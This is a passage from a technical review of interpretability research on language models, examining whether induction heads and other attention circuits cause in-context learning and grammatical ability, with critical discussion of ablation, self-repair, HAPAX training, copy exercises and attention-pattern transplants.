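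If the token-loss difference stayed at 0.15 nats in the masked model while the other two reached 0.40, induction would account for the whole rise. If all three models reached 0.40 at the same time, previous-token information would have raised the difference without induction. A value in between would give a rough estimate of induction's share.

The mask would sometimes block more than induction. In a prompt such as "rose: plant, wolf: animal, oak:", the current token is a colon, so the mask would hide the answers after the two earlier colons. A function-vector head might need those answers to identify the task. Masking only the heads that become induction heads would avoid much of this problem, but other heads could then learn induction. Researchers would have to measure prefix matching in every head throughout the run to know that the circuit was absent.

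## How do redundant circuits mislead tests of importance?

When a circuit and a capability appear together, researchers usually follow up with an ablation, because they can run it on a saved checkpoint without new training. The weights stay fixed, so neither the learning-rate schedule nor the order of the data can explain a fall in the capability score. A large drop is good evidence that the model uses the circuit for the capability at that checkpoint. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the circuit may contribute little, or a backup circuit may do enough of the same work to hide its contribution.

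### Removing heads one at a time

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one attention head at a time, in small models with one to six layers. They first ran each model on a text and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it on the same text again, setting one head's output to zero and forcing the other heads to attend where they had before. Removing a head could therefore change what information later heads passed on, but not where they attended.

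Holding attention patterns fixed during an ablation affects which heads seem to matter. A previous-token head serves the induction circuit by changing where the induction head attends, so an ablation with fixed patterns misses most of its importance. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, removing the previous-token heads made little difference when the attention patterns were fixed. When the patterns could change but the information available for copying could not, removing those heads lowered accuracy to 69.87%.

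In the attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all of the token-loss difference, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues also compared how losses on the same 10,000 tokens changed across the transition and when they removed a head. Removing an induction head tended to change the losses in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the transition.

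Attention-only models suit this test because their logits are a sum, apart from a final rescaling. Each head contributes terms, and the one other term depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Subtracting a head's terms is therefore a sound way to measure its contribution.

In models with MLPs, the logits are no longer a simple sum. An MLP might use the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with either, so removing one would understate its importance. Removing a head could also disrupt an MLP by shifting its inputs, even if the head had no meaningful role. It remains unexplained why removing one induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others, and why no head in the four-layer model stood out as clearly as in the other models. Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations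 as only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism in models with MLPs.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its full-scale models. Larger models have more heads, and each test takes more compute, so the compute needed to remove every head once grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. Testing a model ten times larger takes about 21 times as much compute.

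An ablation also doesn't show which of a head's computations matters. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a finer test on two-layer attention-only models. His team replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one instead of deleting the head. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention avoided 99% of the increase in loss that deleting the head would cause. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and the first token avoided about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution came from attention that this description leaves out.

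### Eight heads that can cover for one another

Olsson and colleagues warned that removing one head at a time can hide the importance of heads that do similar work. Singh and colleagues found a clear case among the eight second-layer heads of their model. They removed each head in turn, then kept one and removed the other seven. Guessing between the two labels in the prompt would give 50% accuracy.

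| Second-layer heads left active | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All but head 3, the strongest | 98 to 99% |
| All but any one of the others | Almost unchanged |
| Head 3 only | 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |
| Head 5 only | 65% |

Head 3 can do nearly the whole task by itself, but a researcher who looked only at the removals might conclude that none of these heads matters much.

Accuracy hides the contributions of the other heads because it can't rise further once the correct label has the highest score. The loss is more sensitive. When the team switched heads on one after another, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition, even when they left out head 3.

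The weaker heads did not mainly make up for head 3's mistakes. Acting alone, head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training prompts. Those prompts tended to be harder for head 5 too, which alone answered 56% of them correctly, compared with 65% of all prompts. But the heads did specialise somewhat in copying. When the team gave each head a perfect attention pattern, heads 1 and 5 made almost no errors on two labels that head 3 copied relatively badly.

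### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a given score if the model falls below that score without it. It is sufficient if the model still reaches the score with the component kept and a stated set of others removed. For an accuracy of 95%, head 3 is sufficient but not necessary, and so are the other seven heads as a group. For 99.5%, each is necessary but not sufficient, because the model needs head 3 and at least some of the others. Calling a head "necessary" therefore means little without specifying the score.

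Whether a head is sufficient also depends on which other parts of the model remain. Head 3 reached 98% with the whole first layer intact, including the previous-token heads it relies on.

Removing all the second-layer heads would lower accuracy far more than the two separate removals combined. Without any of these heads, the model would have no induction circuit and could at best guess between the two labels, so its accuracy would fall by about 50 percentage points. Removing only head 3 lowers accuracy by one or two points, and removing only the other seven lowers it by about two. Together, these two drops leave more than 45 points of the full effect unaccounted for.

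All eight heads behave like induction heads to some degree, so the results don't show that the model can do without induction. Head 3 is dispensable only because other induction heads remain.

### When one head has to learn alone

A head that the finished model can do without might still have been needed during training. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained the network from the same starting weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads active throughout, and did this for each head. Every network reached near-perfect accuracy on its training prompts, but the transition came later than in the full network. Training head 3 with any one other head brought the learning curve close to the original.

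No single head was therefore necessary, but the number of heads affected the timing. If a researcher had blocked head 3 in the full network, the other heads would probably still have produced the rise in accuracy, perhaps somewhat later.

How fast a head learns alone only roughly predicts its role in the full network. Head 3 learned fastest alone and also emerged first in the full network, but Head 1 emerged second there despite being the third slowest to learn alone.

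A network can also use a different algorithm for the same task. In another run, Singh and colleagues forced one head to attend only to the wrong label and left the other heads active. The network learned to copy both labels from the prompt and subtract the wrong one. The researchers had supplied the matching that told the two labels apart, so the network found an alternative only to ordinary copying, not to the whole induction circuit.

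### When later components change their output

The heads in the second layer of Singh and colleagues' model run in parallel, so removing one doesn't change what the others do. In a deeper model, removing a head changes the inputs to every later layer, and those layers may then change their outputs in a way that offsets the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) recount in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that researchers first noticed self-repair in the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads, heads in later layers began to contribute more to the answer. They called these later heads backup name movers. On more varied text, some of the backups copy names even when the model is intact.

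Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used 1,209 prompts whose correct completion was a fact, such as the sport a named player plays. In each test, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how the later layers' direct effects changed. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to a token's logit by going straight to the readout.

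In some cases, one later attention layer contributed more after the removal. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the model's most likely token, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show that canceling a component's contribution and replacing it after removal are different mechanisms. Let an input u set a component to x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the response of a later component. If f = −x, the later component cancels whatever x contributes, and y is always 0. If f is 0 while x is intact but becomes u when a researcher sets x to 0, y is always u. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, although x had no net effect on the output in the first and supplied all of it in the second until the removal.

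Copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small, resembles erasure. When researchers remove the name movers, the name becomes a less likely prediction, and the copy-suppression head lowers the name's score less.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text, using the formula

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

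If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In several model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after a head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

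Part of the repair doesn't require other components to compensate for the missing head. Before the readout, the model divides its hidden state by a measure of that state's size. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If the correct token's logit was 15 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the amplification adds roughly 0.3, enough to account for nearly all the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

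They also found individual neurons that act like McGrath and colleagues' late MLPs. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of an MLP layer's repair, but the neurons involved varied between prompts.

### The counterweight account

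Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, a later component already responds to an earlier component's signal in fixed proportion. Ablating the earlier component changes that signal and so reveals the response, rather than switching the later component on.

They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The team set these core neurons to a range of values between and beyond their values on the two statements, and expressed each setting as a dose:

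dose = 2(m − v) / d

Here v is the value they set, m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and d is the neuron's value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it.

A standard ablation applies a dose that the researcher hasn't chosen. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m = 4 and d = −4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 5, setting it to that average gives a dose of +0.5, which removes half the signal. Two researchers who both say they removed the neuron could therefore find very different amounts of self-repair.

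At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and +1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line for a late neuron gives contributions of about −2.95 with the signal intact, −1.79 with the signal removed and −0.63 with it reversed. The neuron opposed the correct verdict throughout, but less as the signal weakened. After an ordinary ablation, this weaker opposition would look like compensation.

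Of 81 later components across the four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team then tested the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads that their intervention could reach, seven followed a line, all with negative slopes. Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope.

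### What would decide between the accounts

On the older account, some later components take over when an earlier component's work is missing. Rushing and Nanda speculate about how this could happen. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it may also remove the signal that the task still needs doing. If researchers remove that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support of this idea, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers began moving names when they received the hidden state that the name movers normally read.

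Ahmad and colleagues' results are good evidence that many later components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that none of them is a backup. A negative slope shows that a component contributes more as the signal weakens, but the component may still support the answer in the intact model. For example, a component with a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −0.4 would contribute 0.1 with the signal intact and 0.5 without it, much as a backup would.

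The straight line also describes averages over hundreds of prompts, which could change smoothly even if a backup switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt. The test at doses left out of the fit can't establish the shape of the relationship either, because a quadratic curve predicted those points better than the straight line did.

Removing the later component from the intact model would help to decide between the two accounts. The score should rise if the component opposes the answer, and hardly change if it is a dormant backup. It would also help to apply closely spaced doses to individual prompts and see whether the component's contribution stays flat and then jumps, or changes throughout. Each account may be right for some components.

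Whether a second circuit is a backup or a counterweight matters for claims about training. A backup gives the model another way to produce the capability, so the original circuit may not have been necessary. A counterweight can't produce the capability and only reduces the original circuit's net effect. If a circuit adds 1.0 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 in response, removing the circuit lowers the score by only 0.6, because the subtraction disappears too. The circuit's net effect is therefore 0.6, although its direct contribution is 1.0.

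Self-repair may be a smaller problem for induction heads than for name movers. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to undergo it. But they measured only direct effects on the output, and a previous-token head works mainly through other heads. Even without self-repair, several induction heads working in parallel can make each one seem less important than it is, as in Singh and colleagues' model.

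### Backups that form during the rise

If a backup circuit forms in the same training window as the main circuit, the rise in the capability is overdetermined, because either circuit would have been enough to produce it. In an invented example, circuit A forms by step 1,200 and disappears by step 5,000, and circuit B forms by step 1,400. Either circuit alone can raise the token-loss difference from 0.15 to 0.40 nats.

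| Step | Circuits present | Score | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1,200 | A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1,400 | A and B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Circuit A produced the rise in this run, but removing it has an effect only at step 1,200. At step 1,400, removing either circuit alone has no effect, so neither seems to matter. By step 5,000, only B seems to matter, although it formed after the rise. If A had never formed, the score would still have risen, at most 200 steps later. The formation claim is therefore true of A only as a claim about when the score rose, and the indispensability claim is false.

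The score stays at 0.40 nats from step 1,200 onwards, so its curve does not show that B has replaced A. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility for the token-loss difference but did not measure a case. Their ablations suggest that induction heads remained the main mechanism in their small attention-only models until the end of training. But in the second half of training, the six-layer model developed a head that they could not explain. It was not an induction head, yet removing it also resembled undoing the transition.

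Singh and colleagues recorded a handover during which the score changed. Before the transition, the first-layer heads directly helped lower the loss. By the end of training, cutting their direct connection to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The apparent shift from induction heads to function-vector heads in few-shot prompts may be a larger handover, but accuracy was rising then too.

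### Repeating and combining removals

Ablating the circuit at each checkpoint can reveal such a handover if the checkpoints are close enough together. In the example, the public Pythia checkpoints would include steps 1,000 and 2,000 but miss step 1,200, the only one where removing A has an effect. Singh and colleagues point out that this method gives causal evidence about each checkpoint but only correlational evidence about learning. Ablations can show that the model used A at step 1,200 and B at step 5,000, but not whether B would have formed without A.

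Removing groups of components deals with redundancy more directly. If removing A and B together lowers the score by much more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, each can probably make up for the loss of the other. The right group is hard to find. Pythia 1B's 128 attention heads, for example, make 8,128 pairs and more than 340,000 groups of three. Researchers can narrow the search by removing the main circuit first and then looking for heads whose removal now does more damage than before, a method that Ahmad and colleagues attribute to Gong and colleagues. Removing a large group also does more unrelated damage, so the test needs random groups of the same size for comparison. When heads serve several functions, the test also needs the kind of exclusion that Yin and Steinhardt used.

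Keeping one component and removing the rest can reveal an ability that single removals hide, as it did for head 3. This test misses components that work only in combination. It is also hard to apply to a large language model, because removing nearly every head would destroy the inputs the remaining head needs. A more practical version removes all but one of the suspected induction heads and leaves the rest of the model intact. A head that passes this test can support the capability at that checkpoint, but it may not have done so when the capability first appeared.

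## What happens when researchers suppress, encourage or transplant the circuit?

To learn how a model would have developed without a circuit, researchers have to change the circuit during training while disturbing as little else as possible. They also have to check that the change worked, because a network that is still learning may find another way to do what the circuit did.

### Copying without the usual attention pattern

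Şahin and colleagues first tried to block induction heads directly by adding a loss penalty that grew with the heads' average prefix-matching score on repeated random tokens. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those artificial sequences but kept matching and copying in natural language.

When the team computed the penalty on the training text instead, the score fell on both kinds of text. The model could still copy random tokens because its heads attended to a position next to the usual one and read the information there.

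In another attempt, the team reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model then developed about three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as an ordinary model. When the team also reset the optimiser state for those heads, training stalled.

The second attempt shows how experiments of this kind can mislead. A researcher who checked only the prefix-matching score would have seen the induction heads disappear while copying survived, and might have concluded that copying doesn't depend on induction.

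### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues then changed which predictions count toward the loss. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the training text unchanged but drops from the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" twice, the second "Dursley" stays in the model's input, but the model's prediction of it doesn't affect the loss.

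The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on Pythia's data, with Pythia's settings, for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX training excluded 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) from the loss. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's.

Leaving almost a third of the predictions unscored might weaken any ability, so the team trained a control model for 5,000 steps with the same number of positions dropped at random. At that point, accuracy at repeating random tokens was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model's low accuracy therefore came from the choice of positions rather than the number dropped.

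Copying had partly recovered by the end of training, when the HAPAX model repeated random tokens about a third as accurately as the ordinary model, up from a seventh at step 5,000. One of the HAPAX model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, rising gradually over 1,800 steps. In the ordinary model, 12 heads suddenly passed 80%.

These remaining heads may come partly from the random starting weights. The team took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head at step 5,000 of the ordinary run and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Scores rose for two of the three heads that matched prefixes best in the finished HAPAX model. Some heads therefore have a slight tendency towards induction as soon as previous-token information is available.

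### Answers that are not in the prompt

The main test used the 34 new-answer tasks on which copying had inflated the ordinary model's score. The table shows both models' average accuracy when the examples are ordinary and when they never contain the right answer.

| Kind of task (number of tasks) | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
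| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Questions about whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With ordinary examples, the two models score almost the same overall. But without the three passage tasks, where copying an answer from the prompt helps, the HAPAX model averages 20.4% on the remaining 31 tasks and the ordinary model 18.8%.

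The HAPAX model was much worse at tasks whose answer is always in the prompt. For example, it picked the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The intervention therefore greatly impaired copying but barely changed the average score on new answers.

The timing supports the same conclusion. When the examples excluded the answer, accuracy rose at about the same stage of training in both models. In two more pairs of runs with different seeds, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both models together. In the ordinary runs, the token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600.

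That delay may help explain why few-shot accuracy rose as induction heads appeared in the Pythia models Yin and Steinhardt studied. If some of their prompts contained the answer, part of the early rise could have come from models copying the answer.

Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still damaged performance. This counts against the idea that such heads can develop only from strong induction heads.

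### How HAPAX changes more than the circuit

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also rewards the model for avoiding it. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later. The loss excludes the next prediction if "Dursley" follows again, but includes it if "Potter" follows. Copying "Dursley" is therefore wrong whenever the prediction counts, so the model can lower its loss by making "Dursley" less likely.

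The change is large. Aoyama and colleagues found that when a token was repeated in the Pile, the same token followed it as before 54% of the time. An ordinary model therefore does best by giving the old successor a probability of about 54% on average, whereas the best probability for a HAPAX model to give it is zero.

The remaining heads fit this account. Of the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the correct token's score on repeated random sequences, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

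This training biases both comparisons in the table. Ordinary examples often contain the answer, and the HAPAX model has learned to avoid repeating it. On the sentiment task, which has two labels, it scored only 17.4% with ordinary examples. When the examples exclude the answer, avoiding repetition helps, because the right label is the one the prompt has not shown. Its accuracy then rose to 36.8%. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model went from 28.8% to 86.7% on the same task. Much of that gain could come from avoiding the label in the prompt rather than from classifying sentiment better.

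The comparison is fairest on tasks where excluding the answer makes almost no difference, such as word forms and translation. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on both. It formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3%, and plurals 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.9%.

These results are strong evidence that a model can learn such tasks without the usual sudden formation of many strong induction heads. They are weaker evidence that induction contributes nothing, because some copying survived and the training signal shifted towards predictions that copying cannot make. If losing induction lowered accuracy by five percentage points and the shift in the training signal raised it by five, accuracy would not change. The random-dropping control doesn't rule this out, because it covered copying and overall loss but not the 34 tasks.

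A stricter version of HAPAX also dropped pairs of tokens that were only similar to an earlier pair. This reduced copying further but created a new problem by removing 52.5% of the predictions. Random copying was 89% less accurate than in the ordinary model. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% with ordinary examples and 12.8% with the answer excluded.

The remaining copying may have been helping, or the model may have learned less because more than half of its predictions no longer counted. A control with 52.5% of positions dropped at random would help to separate these explanations. The effect also varied by task, as accuracy fell to 23.4% on plurals but rose from 4.3% to 7.9% on translation.

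The main results come from one pair of runs. Results from the 2.8-billion-parameter models are consistent with them, averaging 25.2% with HAPAX and 23.0% without it on ordinary examples. The two extra seeds, run at a different numerical precision and on different hardware, show the same general pattern. All these models are small and lightly trained by current standards, and some tasks were almost too hard for them. Neither billion-parameter model translated more than 3% of the Japanese words correctly.

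### The token-loss difference without copying

Suppressing copying had a very different effect on the score that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the ordinary runs with extra seeds, this difference peaked at 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42. In the matching HAPAX runs, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th.

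The sudden rise therefore depends on the model learning to copy, which supports the formation claim for this score. The scores probably turn negative because the model was trained against repetition, and the 500th token more often completes a pair that has already occurred.

On texts in which copying could predict neither token, the HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary one. But HAPAX training counts only predictions of this kind, so the filtered score favors the HAPAX model. This result shows that context still helps the HAPAX model, but is less useful for deciding which model gains more from it.

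### Adding examples of copying

If induction heads limit a model's in-context learning, strengthening them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by mixing copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Exercises preceded half of the natural texts at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other runs used reversed copies or a mixture of forward and reversed copies.

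They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds per condition. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so the exercises replaced some of the training on natural text.

At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced slightly more heads with induction scores above zero, and these heads appeared in earlier layers. The result reversed at a billion parameters, where the natural-text model had 12 such heads, while the model trained on forward copies had six and its early peaks were lower. The paper's summary that the exercises reliably increased induction activity is too strong for the largest size.

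The extra activity brought no consistent gain. On 14 standard benchmarks with three solved examples, the best copy-trained model's average score was within a few tenths of a percentage point of the natural-text model's at every size. All the averages were below 25%, so the benchmarks may have been too hard to reveal a difference. On 19 simpler tasks with ten examples, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at a billion parameters.

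By contrast, repetitive natural text strengthened induction heads and in-context learning together in the Pythia models that Chen, Luo and Pan retrained. Random tokens encourage the circuit more selectively because they exercise little besides exact copying.

Every copy-trained model was also worse at predicting natural text, as measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Forward copies raised perplexity from 21.8 to 25.8 at the smallest size and from 14.1 to 14.9 at the largest, which correspond to increases in loss of about 0.17 and 0.06 nats. If training on less natural text did equal harm, it could have hidden a benefit from better induction, as Sabry and Belz acknowledge.

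### Did the models depend more on their induction heads?

Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores from the finished models and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in average score on the 19 simpler tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward copies, induction heads removed | Forward copies, random heads removed |
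|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models most. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text makes a model rely on a few induction heads, while the exercises spread the same work over more heads. In their terms, a circuit can become more visible without becoming "load-bearing".

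The evidence for that conclusion is less consistent once we subtract the damage from removing random heads. At half a billion parameters, removing induction heads did 10.4 points more damage than removing random heads in the natural-text model, and 14.1 points more in the model trained on forward copies. Before the subtraction, the natural-text model showed more damage. At the smallest size, removing random heads improved the natural-text model by 17%, which suggests that these percentages are noisy.

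The removals were also less selective than they sound. The rule selected the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, which meant exactly one head per layer in these models. In the smallest natural-text model, only three of the 12 selected heads had an induction score above zero, so some of the damage could come from removing heads that do something other than induction.

The study shows that, at least in small models, a stronger induction score does not necessarily lead to better few-shot performance. It measured heads only at the end of training, so its "earlier" induction heads are the ones in earlier layers. The results therefore cannot show whether making the circuit form sooner would also make the capability appear sooner.

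### Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours

An experiment on grammar gives more support to a causal link. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head might link verbs to their objects, and another might link nouns to their adjectives.

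The team measured this structure by checking how often the best head for each relation picked out the right partner word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

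In three ordinary runs, the structure appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss. Grammatical ability began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards. To find out whether the first change produced the second, the team added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair of words, the term uses the strongest attention from one word to the other across all heads, in both directions. A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the team trained the models further.

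| Treatment of the structure | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing the structure lowered grammatical accuracy by seven percentage points and removed the clear jump. When the team made the structure appear at other points in training, grammatical ability still rose afterward. All the models had the same learning-rate schedule, so the schedule cannot explain why the timing changed.

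Chen and colleagues also checked whether unusually large weight updates could have made the changes look abrupt. Warmup ended at step 10,000, well before the ordinary models' transition. The jumps remained when the team plotted the changes against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, or the approximate length of the path they travelled, instead of training steps.

### Complications in the grammar experiment

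The suppressed models still scored 17 points above chance on grammatical ability, compared with 24 for ordinary models. The structure's formation seems to account for part of this ability, but the rest does not depend on it, contrary to the paper's claim that the structure is necessary. Chen and colleagues note that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it has lost.

Encouraging the structure lowered the loss early in training, but by step 100,000 the loss was much higher than in ordinary models and grammatical accuracy was the same. This may be because grammar needs only a certain amount of the structure, and any more just constrains the heads. Consistent with this, grammatical ability in the encouraged models began to rise before the structure had finished forming.

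Suppressing the structure also changed what else the models learned. Their loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary models. Their predictions improved first for long contexts and later for shorter ones, so they were probably relying more on distant words. The structure and this other strategy compete, so blocking one strengthens the other, and the final score reflects both the loss of the first and the strengthening of the second.

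The effect also depended on the timing of the suppression, so a single suppressed run would have shown only one of several outcomes. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly afterwards, and the model was slightly better at step 100,000, although this advantage faded with longer training. Much longer suppression prevented the sudden rise in structure. The models were worst when the team lifted the suppression while the other strategy was developing.

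Grammatically linked words carry a lot of information about each other, and the penalty discourages strong attention between them in any head, for whatever purpose. Some of the lost accuracy could come from that restriction rather than from the loss of specialised heads. Chen and colleagues recognise that a closely related property could be responsible. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but not grammatically linked would show how much harm such a restriction does by itself.

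The structure did not correlate significantly with grammatical accuracy across 25 finished BERT models trained with different random seeds. Comparing finished models can miss a cause they all share, so this need not contradict the main result. If all 25 models had enough of the structure, the small differences between them would not affect grammar.

### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

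Researchers can transplant part of a later checkpoint into an earlier one instead of retraining the model. Baherwani and colleagues did this with Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size. They tested four abilities, each with a single prompt: copying a string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and completing the sentence about John and Mary with "Mary".

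The runs gained these abilities at different times, and some small models never gained them. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to copy the string. Larger models learned sooner on average.

For each run, the team compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded where each head attended. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, forced one head at a time to use its later attention pattern, and noted how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Finally, they transplanted the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects together. (They excluded heads that were turning into attention sinks.)

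Transplanting the heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Transplanting fewer heads recovered less, so the ability depended on several heads at once. In the copying task, for example, it required both a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied.

The patch changes only where the heads attend. The MLPs, the readout and the information the heads take from each position all come from the earlier checkpoint. Those parts were evidently already good enough on these prompts, so a late change in the readout is unlikely to explain the jump.

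### Why different dates count against the schedule

All the runs at a given size had the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and context length, but the ability appeared at different steps in different runs. The study found that relevant attention patterns changed as the ability appeared. The schedule alone, including the end of warmup, cannot explain abilities that appear thousands of steps apart, though it could still affect how fast each run learns.

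Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the random starting weights. But the order of the training text also differed in the additional runs, so either could have caused it.

Part of the variation may also come from using only one prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times within a single run. Van der Wal and colleagues, who averaged accuracy over whole benchmarks, found much more stable timing in the same family of runs. When a model first solves one prompt may therefore depend as much on that prompt as on when the model learned the underlying skill.

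The study also doesn't date the attention patterns independently of the ability. It finds the two checkpoints on either side of the ability's appearance, then looks for heads whose patterns contribute to the difference between them. To test whether a circuit and a capability vary together, researchers would need to score the same heads at every checkpoint without looking at the capability, then compare when the two appear across runs.

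### Choosing heads by their effect on the same prompt

The way the team chose the 16 heads further weakens the transplant result. They selected the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer on one prompt, then showed that transplanting those heads increased it on the same prompt, where some increase was almost guaranteed.

Suppose transplanting a head's pattern changes the answer's score by a random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Among 150 heads, the 16 largest increases would average about 0.17. If the effects add up, transplanting all 16 would raise the score by about 2.8, even though the average effect is zero.

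Transplanting an attention pattern from a later checkpoint into an earlier one can also supply the answer. If a head in the later checkpoint attends to the token that the model should copy, forcing the earlier checkpoint to attend there points it to the right token on that prompt without giving it the ability to find the token itself.

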